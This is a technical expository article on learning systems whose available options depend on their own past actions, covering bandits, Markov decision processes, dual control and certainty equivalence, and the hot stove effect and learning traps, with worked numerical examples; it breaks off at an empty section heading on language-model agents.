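# Endogenous choice sets: learning systems whose options depend on their own past actions

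## What it means for options to depend on past actions

An endogenous choice set is a set of options that depends on what the chooser did earlier. A student who drops mathematics at sixteen usually cannot take an engineering degree at eighteen, and a firm that signs an exclusive contract with one supplier cannot buy from others until the contract ends. Choices can also add options, as when a traveller learns Portuguese and can then look for work in Lisbon. "Endogenous" means "arising from inside". Exogenous options change for reasons other than the chooser's past actions, as when a shop closes on Sundays.

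The subject gets difficult when the chooser is also a learner. A learner that learns by acting finds out what an option is worth mostly by trying it, so if it loses the option, it may also lose the chance to learn its value. What it has learned so far also affects what it does next, and therefore which options it keeps. Control engineers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have run into versions of this problem, mostly separately and in different vocabularies, so we need to define some terms first.

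### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies programs that learn from rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the field on a loop. The agent (the learning system) starts from a state, which describes its current situation, and selects an action. The environment (everything outside the agent) responds with a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and the loop starts again. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions the streets it can turn into, and the reward the number of parcels it delivers.

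A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of this loop. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. The model assumes the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the present state and action. If the robot's position and charge determine everything that can happen to it next, the route it took is irrelevant.

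When the agent cannot see the full state, how it reached that state may matter again, and the agent needs a memory. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from histories. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, where an observation is whatever the environment shows the agent. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns a probability for each action. Many useful policies depend only on the current state, which is a special case.

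In that definition, the agent has the same actions available after every history. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introductory text, also assumes "for now" that every state offers the same actions. This assumption is only a convenience. The formal definition in *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024), repeated from a 1996 textbook, gives each state its own set of feasible actions. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) lets the feasible set depend on the entire history. The decision-maker chooses how much to consume in each period, within limits that may depend on all past consumption.

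In Haskell's notation, A(h) is the choice set, the options the system can select after history h. The choice set is endogenous if different earlier actions by the system would have led to a different A(h), with all outside events held the same.

The clause about outside events is there because options often vary for reasons unrelated to the system. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) is motivated by online advertising, where the available ads change as campaigns expire. Even this kind of variation affects good planning. In the paper's example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1/2 per step, or move to a second state for a reward of 1/2. From there, one way back gives a reward of 1 but is available only with probability p, and the other gives no reward. Moving is better than staying only if p is above one half.

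In the endogenous case, two policies can face different choice sets in the same round purely because they acted differently before. *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) identifies this feature in a type of bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options, called "arms", with unknown average pay-offs. In this version, playing an arm takes it out of use for a fixed number of rounds, as when a computing job occupies a machine. In a "sleeping" bandit problem, by contrast, some arms are unavailable in some rounds, but every policy faces the same available arms in the same round. Policies are harder to compare in the blocking problem because the best available option in a given round can differ between them.

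### What past actions can change

In the most literal case, past actions change which options exist. Basu and colleagues show that this matters even to a player who knows every pay-off and so has nothing to learn. For example, suppose a player has four arms to choose from. Two of them pay 1 and are then unavailable for three rounds. A third pays slightly less than 1 and is then unavailable for one round, and the fourth pays nothing and is always available. A greedy player, who always takes the best available arm, plays the two good arms and then the third, which leaves only the fourth arm for the next round. This player earns just under 3 every four rounds. A player who uses the third arm every second round, and alternates the two good arms in between, earns just under 4.

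Actions also open options. The running example in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) is a maze where an agent that picks up a key can later pass through a locked door. Similarly, a software agent that saves a new tool can call it in its next task.

Past actions can also change which options the system knows about. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) distinguish the actions that are possible in a state from the smaller set that the decision-maker is aware of. For example, a first-time video-game player may not know that the game responds to head movements. She can play only the actions she is aware of, plus an "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new one. The options that a decision-maker knows about and can examine form her consideration set, and for this player the consideration set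 is the choice set, even if the game permits other actions. In *The Origins of Options*, Smaldino and Richerson (2012) complain that research on decisions has mostly ignored how consideration sets form, because experimenters give subjects a ready-made list of options. They point out that holding up a restaurant is not an option for someone who has never learned to use a pistol.

A system may also know about an option that its policy would never try. A policy's support is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. Smaldino and Richerson describe a regular customer who orders his usual breakfast without opening the menu; the menu lists a dozen dishes, but habit has reduced his options to one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that run on large language models, defines a formal counterpart, the capability boundary of a policy,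 as the set of problems the policy would solve at least once given unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of interaction steps. Training expands this boundary only if it raises the success rate on some problem from zero, so an increase from 1 percent to 60 percent leaves the boundary unchanged.

Dropping an action from the policy's support does not change A(h), since a different policy could still select that action. But someone who only observes the system's behaviour cannot distinguish this case from the other two, because the action is absent from the record in all three. Each case needs a different remedy. A missing option needs to be restored, an unknown one needs to be pointed out, and for one that the policy ignores, making the system choose at random occasionally may be enough.

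Endogenous choice sets differ from endogenous information, where the choice set stays fixed and only the data depend on what the system does. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example. An agent picks from the same finite set of actions in every period, and each action has its own probability distribution over outcomes, so the agent's choice determines what kind of data it sees. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) deals with the practical problem that, when outcomes depend on the decision taken, past records cannot show how well an untried decision would have done. A shop that has always charged £10 has no sales figures for £12, but it can still charge £12 tomorrow. If its choice set were endogenous, its past pricing might have removed that option.

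### An example over three periods

Suppose a system chooses three times between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 each time. Option B's reward is either always 0 or always 1.6, with equal odds, and a single trial reveals which. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward, averaged over the two possibilities for B.

B yields 0.8 on average, 0.2 less than A, but trying it may show that it is better than A. As long as both options remain, the system can then take B if it turned out well and A otherwise, which yields an average of 1.3 per remaining period. Over three periods, trying B first yields an average total of 0.8 + 1.3 + 1.3 = 3.4, while trying it second yields 1 + 0.8 + 1.3 = 3.1. Trying B in the third period leaves no time to use the result.

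The following variants change only the rule for the choice set. In one, choosing A permanently removes B as an option, and in another, choosing B removes A.

| Plan | Nothing closes | Choosing A closes B | Choosing B closes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try B first | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Try B second | 3.1 | impossible | 2.6 |
| Try B third | 2.8 | impossible | 2.8 |
| A throughout | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If choosing A closes B, the best plan is the same as before, but the system must try B first if it tries B at all. If choosing B closes A, trying B commits the system to B for every remaining choice. A system that tries B first gets B's average of 0.8 three times, for a total of 2.4. Trying B later loses less, but the best plan is to choose A every time, which means the system never learns what B was worth.

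Beliefs and pay-offs are identical in all three columns. In each column, the system decides whether and when it observes B's true value, which *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) classes as one type of endogenous uncertainty. If one system goes straight for B and another takes A three times, they may differ only in what happens to the other option. The second system is not necessarily more timid or less optimistic about B.

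More time does not make the experiment in the last column more worthwhile. If both options stay open, a system with N periods ahead of it should try B at once when the probability that B is good exceeds 1/(1 + 0.6N). This threshold falls from about 36 percent for three periods to 14 percent for ten, because a longer future gives the system more chances to use what it learns. If choosing B closes A, the threshold is 62.5 percent for any number of periods, because the system cannot return to A after learning that B is bad.

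Hüyük and Doshi-Velez measure this dependence on a later option with a strategic link score, which is the drop in the probability of an earlier decision when a later one becomes unavailable. In their maze, the earlier decision is fetching the key and the later one is going through the door. If the door is blocked, an optimal agent no longer fetches the key. In the three-period example where no option closes, the corresponding decisions are trying B and going back to A. If the system cannot return to A in the second period after a bad result, the value of trying B first falls from 3.4 to 2.9, which is below the 3.1 for trying it second. The probability of trying B first therefore drops from 1 to 0, the largest drop possible.

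Environmental economists study a related problem, whether to build on a piece of wild land now or later. The OECD defines their term quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes the usual set-up, in which returns are uncertain and waiting for a period resolves the uncertainty, so the cautious choice also provides information. In the three-period example, by contrast, only a trial reveals anything about B, so a system that postpones the trial earns a steady 1 and learns nothing.

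### The objection that this is an ordinary Markov decision process

Arguably, none of this needs a new concept, because any fact about the past that matters can be included in the state. If the state in the three-period example records the period, what the system knows about B, and which options are still open, each version becomes an ordinary MDP with a handful of states that can be solved by hand. Boutilier and colleagues call this approach "an obvious way" to handle changing action sets. In the worst case, the entire history can serve as the state, and Haskell identifies when a smaller state is enough. Roughly, the smaller state must distinguish any two histories that leave different options feasible.

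As a point about representation this is right, though the representation can be enormous. Listing the available actions in the state can multiply the number of states by 2 for every action, so twenty actions turn one state into about a million. Boutilier and colleagues escape by proving that a simple ranking of actions in each original state is enough: take the highest-ranked action that happens to be available. Their proof relies on availability that does not depend on the history once the current state is given. If using an action today removes it tomorrow, a fixed ranking can fail, as it did for the greedy player with four arms. Basu and colleagues show that finding the best schedule in their problem is computationally hard even with every pay-off and delay known, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. (They also found a consolation for learners: the best arm's absence forces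 the player to try others, which teaches it about them at no extra cost.)

The more serious reply is that an MDP with the history in its state specifies what follows each action, including which options will remain, but a learner may not know that rule. If the state is the whole history, the system never visits the same state twice in one run, so it can't estimate anything from repeated visits unless it assumes that some histories are alike, and it doesn't know which histories leave it with similar options.

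Halpern and colleagues prove that an MDP can represent a problem even when no algorithm can reliably learn its optimal policy. Their simplest case has one state and two actions. The decision-maker knows the worse action. She also knows that exactly one better action exists and what its reward is, but she can play it only after discovering it. The chance that her t-th attempt at exploring succeeds is 1/(t + 1)². The probability that t attempts all fail is therefore (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 3/4 after one attempt, 2/3 after two, and above 1/2 however many she makes. An MDP can represent this problem, and the optimal policy is to play the better action, but no algorithm can learn that policy with probability greater than 1/2.

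How much this proves depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as exploration continues. If the chances of success on successive attempts add up to a finite number, as they do here, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play. If the sum grows without limit, Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that eventually plays near-optimally, and does so in a reasonable time when each attempt has the same chance of success. The sum grows without limit in a random search through a finite, well-understood list of possibilities. It might be finite in a search for a mathematical proof, since each failure makes it more likely that there is no proof to find.

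Sometimes nobody can list all the actions in advance. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) considers systems to which an outside process keeps adding new actions, such as a tutoring system that receives new lessons. It argues that the usual method fails here because the set of states would have to change from one episode to the next. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) goes further in a theory of biological agency, distinguishing organisms that move around in a fixed space of possibilities from those that rebuild the space. The larger space could still be written down as an MDP afterwards, once its contents were known, but this would be more useful for studying the system's history than for the learner.

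A system may also not know the rule for its choice set when errors are permanent. Suppose a system in the three-period example knows that one choice closes the other, but not which. If choosing A closes B, it should choose B first, and it loses 0.4 by starting with A. If choosing B closes A, it should choose A first, and it loses 0.6 by starting with B. It learns which rule holds immediately after making the choice that depended on it. Randomising helps a little. A system that starts with B 40 percent of the time loses 0.24 on average under either rule, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

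The objector can respond by adding this uncertainty to the state, as a probability for each rule, and computing the best plan from there. At even odds, the best plan on average over the two rules is to open with A, worth 3.0 against 2.9. If A does close B, the system still loses its 0.4 and has no later period in which to recover it. With many fresh starts under the same rule, the difficulty would mostly disappear, because the system would learn the rule from one spoiled run and its average loss per run would shrink towards zero.

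## Steering a system while learning how it responds

Control engineers encountered the conflict between acting and learning in problems where the options stay the same. At each step, a controller picks an input, such as a rudder angle or a drug dose, from a fixed set. In the notation of the previous section, A(h) is the same after every history h. The controller's past inputs affect only the data it has, so its information is endogenous but its choice set is not.

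The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this problem in 1960 and called it dual control. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, summarises his observation that a controller of an uncertain process has to direct it towards a goal and also probe it, disturbing it to find out how it responds. A single input has to serve both purposes. For example, a pilot who holds the stick still in an unfamiliar aircraft flies smoothly but doesn't learn how it turns.

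### When estimating and acting can be separated

A controller does not need to probe in one important class of problems, which engineers call linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems. Suppose an autopilot has to keep a boat on a straight line. The boat is at distance x from the line, the autopilot makes a correction u, and the waves add a random push w, so the next distance is x + u + w. The autopilot cannot observe x directly, but it gets a satellite fix y = x + z, where z is the error of the fix.

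The problem is linear because the next distance and the fix are sums, so doubling a correction doubles its effect. It is Gaussian because w and z follow bell curves. It is quadratic because the penalty is the square of the distance, usually plus a term for the square of the correction. Being 20 metres off is therefore penalised four times as much as being 10 metres off. The most important condition here is that the fix is equally accurate whatever the autopilot does.

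The autopilot estimates its position with a Kalman filter, which keeps a best guess m and a variance P measuring its uncertainty. At each step the filter predicts the new position, then moves the guess part of the way from the prediction towards the fix, going further when the prediction is less certain. Suppose the current guess, the waves and the fix each have a variance of 1. The waves raise the variance of the prediction to 2, the filter moves the guess two thirds of the way to the fix, and P falls to 2/3. The correction u shifts the prediction by a known amount but does not affect any of these numbers, and the autopilot could calculate every future value of P before leaving the harbour.

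The autopilot chooses its correction using the rule that would be best if it knew x exactly, with the estimate m in place of x. Treating an estimate as if it were true is called certainty equivalence. By the separation principle, a Kalman filter followed by this rule is optimal in the LQG problem among all rules that use the measurements so far. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook treatment, proves this by rewriting the expected cost as a part that the control cannot affect plus a square that it can reduce to zero. For the boat, if only the next distance counts, the expected cost is (m + u)² + P + 1, where the 1 comes from the waves. The autopilot sets u = −m, which makes the square zero, but it cannot affect P or the 1.

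### An unknown gain

A controller may not know how strongly the system responds to its inputs. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies perhaps the simplest version of this problem, y = θu + e, where the output y is the input u times an unknown gain θ, plus noise e with variance 1. For example, u could be how far a farmer departs from the usual dose of fertiliser, in either direction, y the change from the normal yield, and e the effect of the weather.

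Dividing y by u gives θ + e/u, which is a measurement of θ with variance 1/u². Each trial therefore adds u² to the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the farmer's estimate, so the farmer learns more from larger departures from the usual dose. If the variance starts at 1, an input of 0, which is the usual dose, leaves it at 1, an input of 1 cuts it to 0.5, and an input of 2 cuts it to 0.2.

Suppose the farmer's extra profit, after paying for the fertiliser, is θu − u²/2. The best departure is then u = θ, and the loss from any other choice is proportional to (u − θ)², one of the cost functions that Wang and colleagues use. If the farmer's guess for θ is m, with variance P, the expected value of (u − θ)² is (u − m)² + P. The certainty-equivalent choice, u = m, therefore minimises this year's expected loss.

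Dynamic programming finds the best plan by working backwards from the end. In the last year the farmer has no further use for information, so he picks u = m and expects to lose P. In the year before, he should choose u to minimise

(u − m)² + P + P/(1 + Pu²).

The last term, the information term, is the variance that will remain next year, and therefore next year's expected loss. It shrinks as u moves away from zero in either direction. With m = 1 and P = 1, the best input is about 1.2 instead of 1, which reduces the two-year loss only slightly, from 1.50 to 1.45.

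The difference is much larger for a farmer who thinks the usual dose is about right but is very unsure. With m = 0 and P = 4, he sets u = 0 under certainty equivalence and loses 4 each year, or 8 over the two years. The best plan is to depart from the usual dose by about 0.87 in either direction in the first year. This adds 0.75 to that year's loss but cuts the variance to 1, so the two-year total is 5.75. Over ten years, a certainty-equivalent farmer who starts at zero loses 40, because he learns nothing from the usual dose that would change his guess. If he probed once in the first year and then followed his estimate, he would lose at most 13.75.

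The farmer could have chosen any dose in all ten years, but his record looks exactly like that of a farmer who has established that the usual dose is right. An evaluator who has only the list of actions cannot distinguish the two, and would need to see the variance or have the farmer try another dose.

Probing is not always worthwhile, even when it would be informative. With m = 0 and P = 1, the best two-year plan is to stay at zero, because any departure raises the loss in the first year by more than it lowers the loss in the second.

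### Why the exact solution is usually out of reach

Adding a third year makes the problem much harder, because the farmer then needs a formula for the smallest possible two-year loss at every m and P. Setting the derivative of the two-year loss to zero gives (u − m)(1 + Pu²)² = P²u. This is a fifth-degree equation in u, and such equations have no general formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. He would then have to average the resulting loss over all the yields he might see, minimise again, and repeat this for each additional year. Wang and colleagues report that the recursion generally has no closed-form solution, even in this simplified model.

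A computer can still solve the farm problem approximately, because two numbers describe everything the farmer believes about θ. With ten unknown gains, the belief has 10 means and 55 variances and covariances, and a table with ten values for each would have 10⁶⁵ entries. When beliefs do not follow a bell curve, a few numbers may not describe them. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general equation as computationally intractable except in special cases, such as systems with finitely many states.

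Engineers therefore use approximations. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) adds an exploration bonus to an ordinary control problem, and the problem remains easy to solve. The controller in *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) plans only a limited number of steps ahead, but accounts for how each input will affect its uncertainty.

### When the controller can ignore the information term

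Since the full problem is so hard, it is useful to know when probing has no value. In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse proposed a theorem that addresses this. They said that the control has a dual effect if past inputs influence both the state and the variance of the estimation error (or the covariance matrix, when there are several unknowns). According to their theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for linear dynamics and quadratic costs if and only if the control has no dual effect. The boat meets this condition, but the farm does not.

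In a 2023 paper, Derpich and Yüksel disproved the half of the theorem that says certainty equivalence requires the absence of a dual effect. They found an error in the original argument and gave a counterexample in which inputs affect the estimation error but the certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal. The other half, that certainty equivalence holds when there is no dual effect, is still valid. Engineers rely on it when they design the estimator and the controller separately.

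Wang and colleagues use the unknown-gain model to look for the reason. When an input produces an informative observation, the variance P falls by η, and the guess m moves by a random amount whose variance is also η. Suppose the expected future cost is m² + λP for some λ. The change in m raises the average of m² by η, while the fall in P lowers λP by λη. If λ = 1, the two changes cancel. The input still affects how accurate the guess will be, but not the expected future cost, so the certainty-equivalent input is best for that step. If λ is above 1, the controller should use a larger input to learn more.

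For a general future cost J(m, P), under some smoothness conditions, the changes cancel everywhere exactly when ∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m², which is the heat equation. Wang and colleagues show that its solutions are the costs that equal the controller's expected cost if it were told θ. Information therefore has no value to a controller that would gain nothing from being told θ. The farmer's final-year loss, J = P, fails this test because he would lose nothing if he knew θ.

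When λ is below 1, the controller does better by avoiding information. This cannot happen if J is the true cost under optimal future decisions, since an optimal controller could always ignore what it learned. It can happen when an engineer approximates a J that is too hard to compute, and the test can then reveal that the approximation penalises learning. The analysis covers a single step of the recursion with an arbitrary J, so it does not show that certainty equivalence is optimal throughout any particular problem with several periods.

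### Inputs that affect the sensor

A controller can also face a dual effect when it knows every parameter of the system. In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) keep the linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost of the LQG problem and change only the sensor. In one dimension, the sensor measures (C₀ + C₁u)x plus noise, where C₀ and C₁ are known constants. This observation is bilinear because it contains the product of the input u and the state x. A robot that has to push on an object to measure its position faces roughly this problem.

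A Kalman filter still gives the best estimate, but its variance now depends on the input. As in the farm example, the dynamic-programming equation gains an information term, which here has the form γ/((C₀ + C₁u)² + κ) with positive constants γ and κ. This term is largest when C₀ + C₁u = 0, where the sensor returns only noise.

The standard LQG controller may choose that input because its calculation leaves out the sensor's dependence on u. Sattar and colleagues prove that if it does, and the measurement noise is small enough, the input is a local maximum of the cost. With the numbers from their one-dimensional simulation, the LQG input is about −0.05. If the blind spot is also there, the best inputs are about 0.14 and −0.25, and they reduce the part of the expected cost that depends on the first input from 0.65 to 0.20. When the blind spot is far from the LQG input, the two controllers perform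 about equally well. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) also finds cases where LQG control is optimal and others where it is a local maximum, so knowing only that a system has a dual effect is little help in predicting how much separation will raise the cost.

In the worst case, which resembles the farmer's ten years at the usual dose, C₀ = 0 and the initial estimate is zero. The LQG controller then applies no input, its sensor picks up nothing, and its estimate never leaves zero. If the system is unstable, the true state can grow without bound. Sattar and colleagues suggest randomising the initial estimate. They also prove that the estimation error stays bounded under any inputs if the sensor has a component that the inputs cannot cancel and that is enough to track the state.

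Corva finds that an even smaller change is enough. The sensor is linear and the input does not affect it directly, but its noise depends on the state. In the boat example, suppose the variance of the fix is 1 + x² instead of 1, and the boat's estimated position is 0. If the boat stays there, P falls to 2/3 as before. If it moves to x = 2, the variance of the fix is 5 and P falls only to about 1.43, so where the boat goes affects how accurately it can estimate its position. This calculation uses the noise level at the predicted position, which is an approximation.

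### Randomising only while the data are insufficient

Minimax control is another approach, which optimizes for the worst case instead of the average case. The designer treats the unknown parameters and disturbances as if an opponent chose them, and looks for the control rule with the best guaranteed performance. Minimax control has produced some of the few exact solutions in the field.

Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solves a problem in which the sign of the controller's effect is unknown. In one dimension, the state x grows to 1.1x at each step without control, and an input u adds u in one version of the system and −u in the other. No fixed proportional rule, u = −kx, can stabilise both versions, because any k that shrinks the state in one makes it grow faster in the other.

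Suppose x = 1. An input of size 1.1 brings the state to 0 if the controller guesses the sign correctly and to 2.2 otherwise. If the controller guessed by a fixed rule, the opponent would make sure the guess was wrong. If the controller guesses by tossing a fair coin, the expected square of the next state is 2.42 under either sign. If it did nothing, the square would be only 1.21 at this step, but it would learn nothing about the sign.

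Rantzer's controller compares its accumulated evidence with a threshold, which is this 2.42, or 2(αx)² for a general growth factor α. If the evidence exceeds the threshold, the controller treats its best estimate as true. Otherwise it randomises its input, and the weaker the evidence, the closer the average input is to zero. With half the required evidence in the one-dimensional case, it could choose the input its estimate favours with probability 3/4 and the opposite input with probability 1/4. Because the threshold grows with x², weak evidence is enough when the state is close to its target and a mistake would do little harm.

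The exact solution requires perfect measurements of the state, no penalty for using the input, and an input effect that is known except for its sign. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, allows a wider range of input effects for systems with a single input, but assumes that the rest of the dynamics is known. He also replaces the earlier paper's equation with an inequality, whose solution gives a guaranteed upper bound on the total penalty. In a simulation of an unstable system with two state variables, the controller does nothing for three steps because exploring is not worthwhile in that region. It then randomises for one step and quickly learns the parameters. The simulation is one example with chosen numbers, but the bound holds for every system in the permitted range.

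Successful control can slow learning. In simulations of the 2025 controller with 10 and 100 state variables, the estimates improve more slowly once the system is on target, because it then produces less data. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* states that in linear-quadratic problems, running a near-optimal controller does not give enough information to work out the optimal one. For example, suppose the next state is ax + bu plus noise, with a and b unknown, and the controller always uses u = −0.5x. The data then determine only a − 0.5b. If that is 0.5, a and b could both be 1, or a could be 1.2 and b could be 1.4, and more data under the same rule will not distinguish the two cases. Years of records from a well-run plant may therefore be of little use for predicting how it would respond to a different controller.

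### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Discussions of separation often cite a problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. It has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, but the best controller is not linear. Bayer and colleagues mention both this problem and control-dependent observations as reasons certainty equivalence can fail, but the two failures have different causes.

Witsenhausen's problem has two controllers that act in turn. The first sees the starting position exactly and incurs a penalty for shifting it. The second sees the shifted position only through noise but can move it without penalty. The pair then incurs a penalty equal to the square of the final distance from zero. For some penalties and noise levels, the first controller does better by moving the position to one of a few widely spaced points than by following any linear rule. The second can then usually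 tell from its noisy reading which point the first chose, so the first controller's action partly serves as a message.

This resembles probing, because one action affects how accurate a later estimate will be. But the difficulty would disappear if the second controller had the first one's observations and actions. It could then calculate the position exactly and cancel it at no cost, so the first controller would not need to move and the total cost would be zero. Corva attributes the failure to this split in information, which control theorists call a nonclassical information structure. The farmer has no such split, because he remembers every dose and yield. A better memory would not tell him what happens at a dose he has never tried.

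## Avoiding an option after a bad result

A learner can stop learning about an option after one unlucky trial, just as the farmer who stays at the usual dose learns nothing about other doses. If a diner has a poor meal at a new restaurant, she may not go back, and then she will never find out if the kitchen was only having a bad night. If she had instead visited a mediocre restaurant on its best night, she would have returned, and the next few meals would have corrected her opinion.

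Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will not jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. A manager may therefore seem to dislike risk when she has only learned from an incomplete record, because she stopped trying options that went badly.

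The restaurant stays open, so the diner's choice set doesn't change. Only her information is endogenous. Her policy now gives the restaurant a probability of zero, so she no longer gets the data that might have changed the policy.

### Why the average comes out too low

Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias can arise when a learner samples an option less, even if it never drops the option completely. Suppose an option's pay-offs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner takes two draws. If their average is positive, it takes ten more; otherwise, it takes only one more. It then averages all its draws. The expected final average is −0.141, below the true mean of 0, even though every draw is fair and the arithmetic is correct.

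The bias comes from the weight of the first two draws in the final average. After those two draws, half of all learners have an average above zero and half below, by a mean of 0.564 in either direction. Later draws have an expected value of 0, so they pull the average towards zero, and ten draws pull it closer than one does.

| Start | Mean of first two draws | Further draws | Weight of first two draws | Expected final average |
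|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | +0.564 | 10 | 2/12 | +0.094 |
| Unlucky | −0.564 | 1 | 2/3 | −0.376 |

The two figures in the last column average −0.141. Most learners also finish below zero. About 37 percent of the lucky starters fall below zero, but only about 20 percent of the unlucky ones climb above it. Denrell reports that 58.7 percent of all averages are negative, while an exact calculation gives 58.5 percent.

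More generally, suppose the learner takes k draws, then h more if their average exceeds a cutoff c, and l more if it does not. If the true mean is 0 and the pay-offs have standard deviation σ, the expected final average is

−[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/(2σ²)).

The bias disappears if h = l and becomes positive if the learner samples more after a bad start. Its size grows with the noise. In the example, raising σ from 1 to 5 changes the bias from −0.141 to −0.705. If the learner takes no further draws after a bad start (l = 0), the bias with σ = 1 is −0.235. A cutoff far from the true mean makes the bias small, because nearly all learners then take the same number of draws.

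Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any distribution. The expected final average always equals the true mean plus the covariance between the first average and its weight in the final one. If good starts lead to more draws, high first averages get low weights, so the covariance is negative.

An evaluator with the raw data from many learners can remove the bias by pooling the draws. In the example, a lucky starter contributes twelve draws with an expected total of 1.13, and an unlucky starter contributes three with an expected total of −1.13, so the totals cancel. The bias comes from giving every learner's average the same weight. An evaluator who has only the learners' final opinions, without the number of draws behind each, cannot make this correction.

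### Learners who allow for sample size

The learner above gives an average of three draws the same weight as an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the option's possible values, and moves away from it only as far as the data justify. In Denrell's version, each learner has its own option, whose true mean comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learners use this distribution as their prior. As before, they take two draws, then ten more if their estimate is positive and one more if not.

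The learners' estimates average exactly 0, as they would under any sampling rule, because a rational learner that could predict that further draws would lower its estimate should already have lowered it. But 53.4 percent of the learners finish with a negative estimate when the pay-offs have a variance of 1, and 57.7 percent do when the pay-offs are much noisier. The average can still be 0 because negative estimates usually rest on three draws and stay close to the prior, while positive ones usually rest on twelve and can move further away. With a variance of 1, the positive estimates are on average about 15 percent larger in magnitude than the negative ones.

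Denrell describes this majority as underestimating, which is true only relative to the average option. For each learner's own option, the remaining uncertainty is a bell curve centred on the estimate, so the true mean is equally likely to be above or below it. A Bayesian learner with a correct prior therefore can't improve its estimate by reasoning better, but it can still give up on a good option. An outsider who counts opinions might conclude that most options are below average, when only half are.

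### People who see only the results of their own choices

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. The students saw only the result of the button they pressed, and they pressed the one with the higher average 48 percent of the time. Four students pressed it only once or twice. Two others never pressed it, so a bad result from it cannot explain why they avoided it.

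In earlier experiments with the same pay-offs, people chose the better button 63 percent of the time, and Fujikawa attributes the difference to a stronger hot stove effect. This is weak evidence, because the earlier participants also saw only their own pay-offs. People also tend to rely on their last few results, which has the opposite effect. Those results often contain no zeros, which makes the risky button look as if it pays 4 points against the other button's 3.

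A comparison that changes only the feedback is more informative. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) had 101 people play a beekeeper who visits hives and decides whether to harvest honey. The bees varied in their legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. One combination of two features, such as striped bodies with six legs, marked the dangerous bees, which made up four of the 16 varieties. Harvesting earned 2 cents from friendly bees and cost 10 cents with dangerous ones, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. One group learned what was in a hive only if they harvested, while the other also found out what was in the hives they avoided.

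Each variety of bee in this game always gives the same result, so luck plays no part. A player stung by a striped, six-legged bee may decide that striped bees sting and avoid them all, including friendly two-legged ones that she may never have tried. Her rule prevents every sting, so nothing prompts her to revise it. But of every 16 hives, 12 are friendly, and she harvests from only 8 of those. Rich and Gureckis call this a learning trap.

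After 64 trials, both groups took a test without feedback. Those who had seen all results chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, against 71.5 percent for those who had seen only the results of their harvests. The second group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule better, and they thought 35.8 percent of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2 percent in the first group, a marginally significant difference. The first group was more accurate but did not score significantly more points, partly because a few of its members harvested almost everywhere and lost points as a result.

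Rich and Gureckis also ran a computer model of category learning on a similar task. The model fell into the trap when it saw only the results of its own harvests. It avoided the trap when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials, so the trap depended on which results were missing rather than how many.

Their simulations suggested two remedies: giving each variety distinctive features, and hiding a random feature on some trials so that the learner has to use the others. Both helped the model after long training, but hiding features made the model perform worse when the simulation was as short as the experiment with people. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports later experiments in which people still fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have helped. Age seems to matter more than these interventions. *Children are more exploratory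 and learn more than adults* reports that preschool and early school-age children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned the task's true structure better.

### Language-model agents

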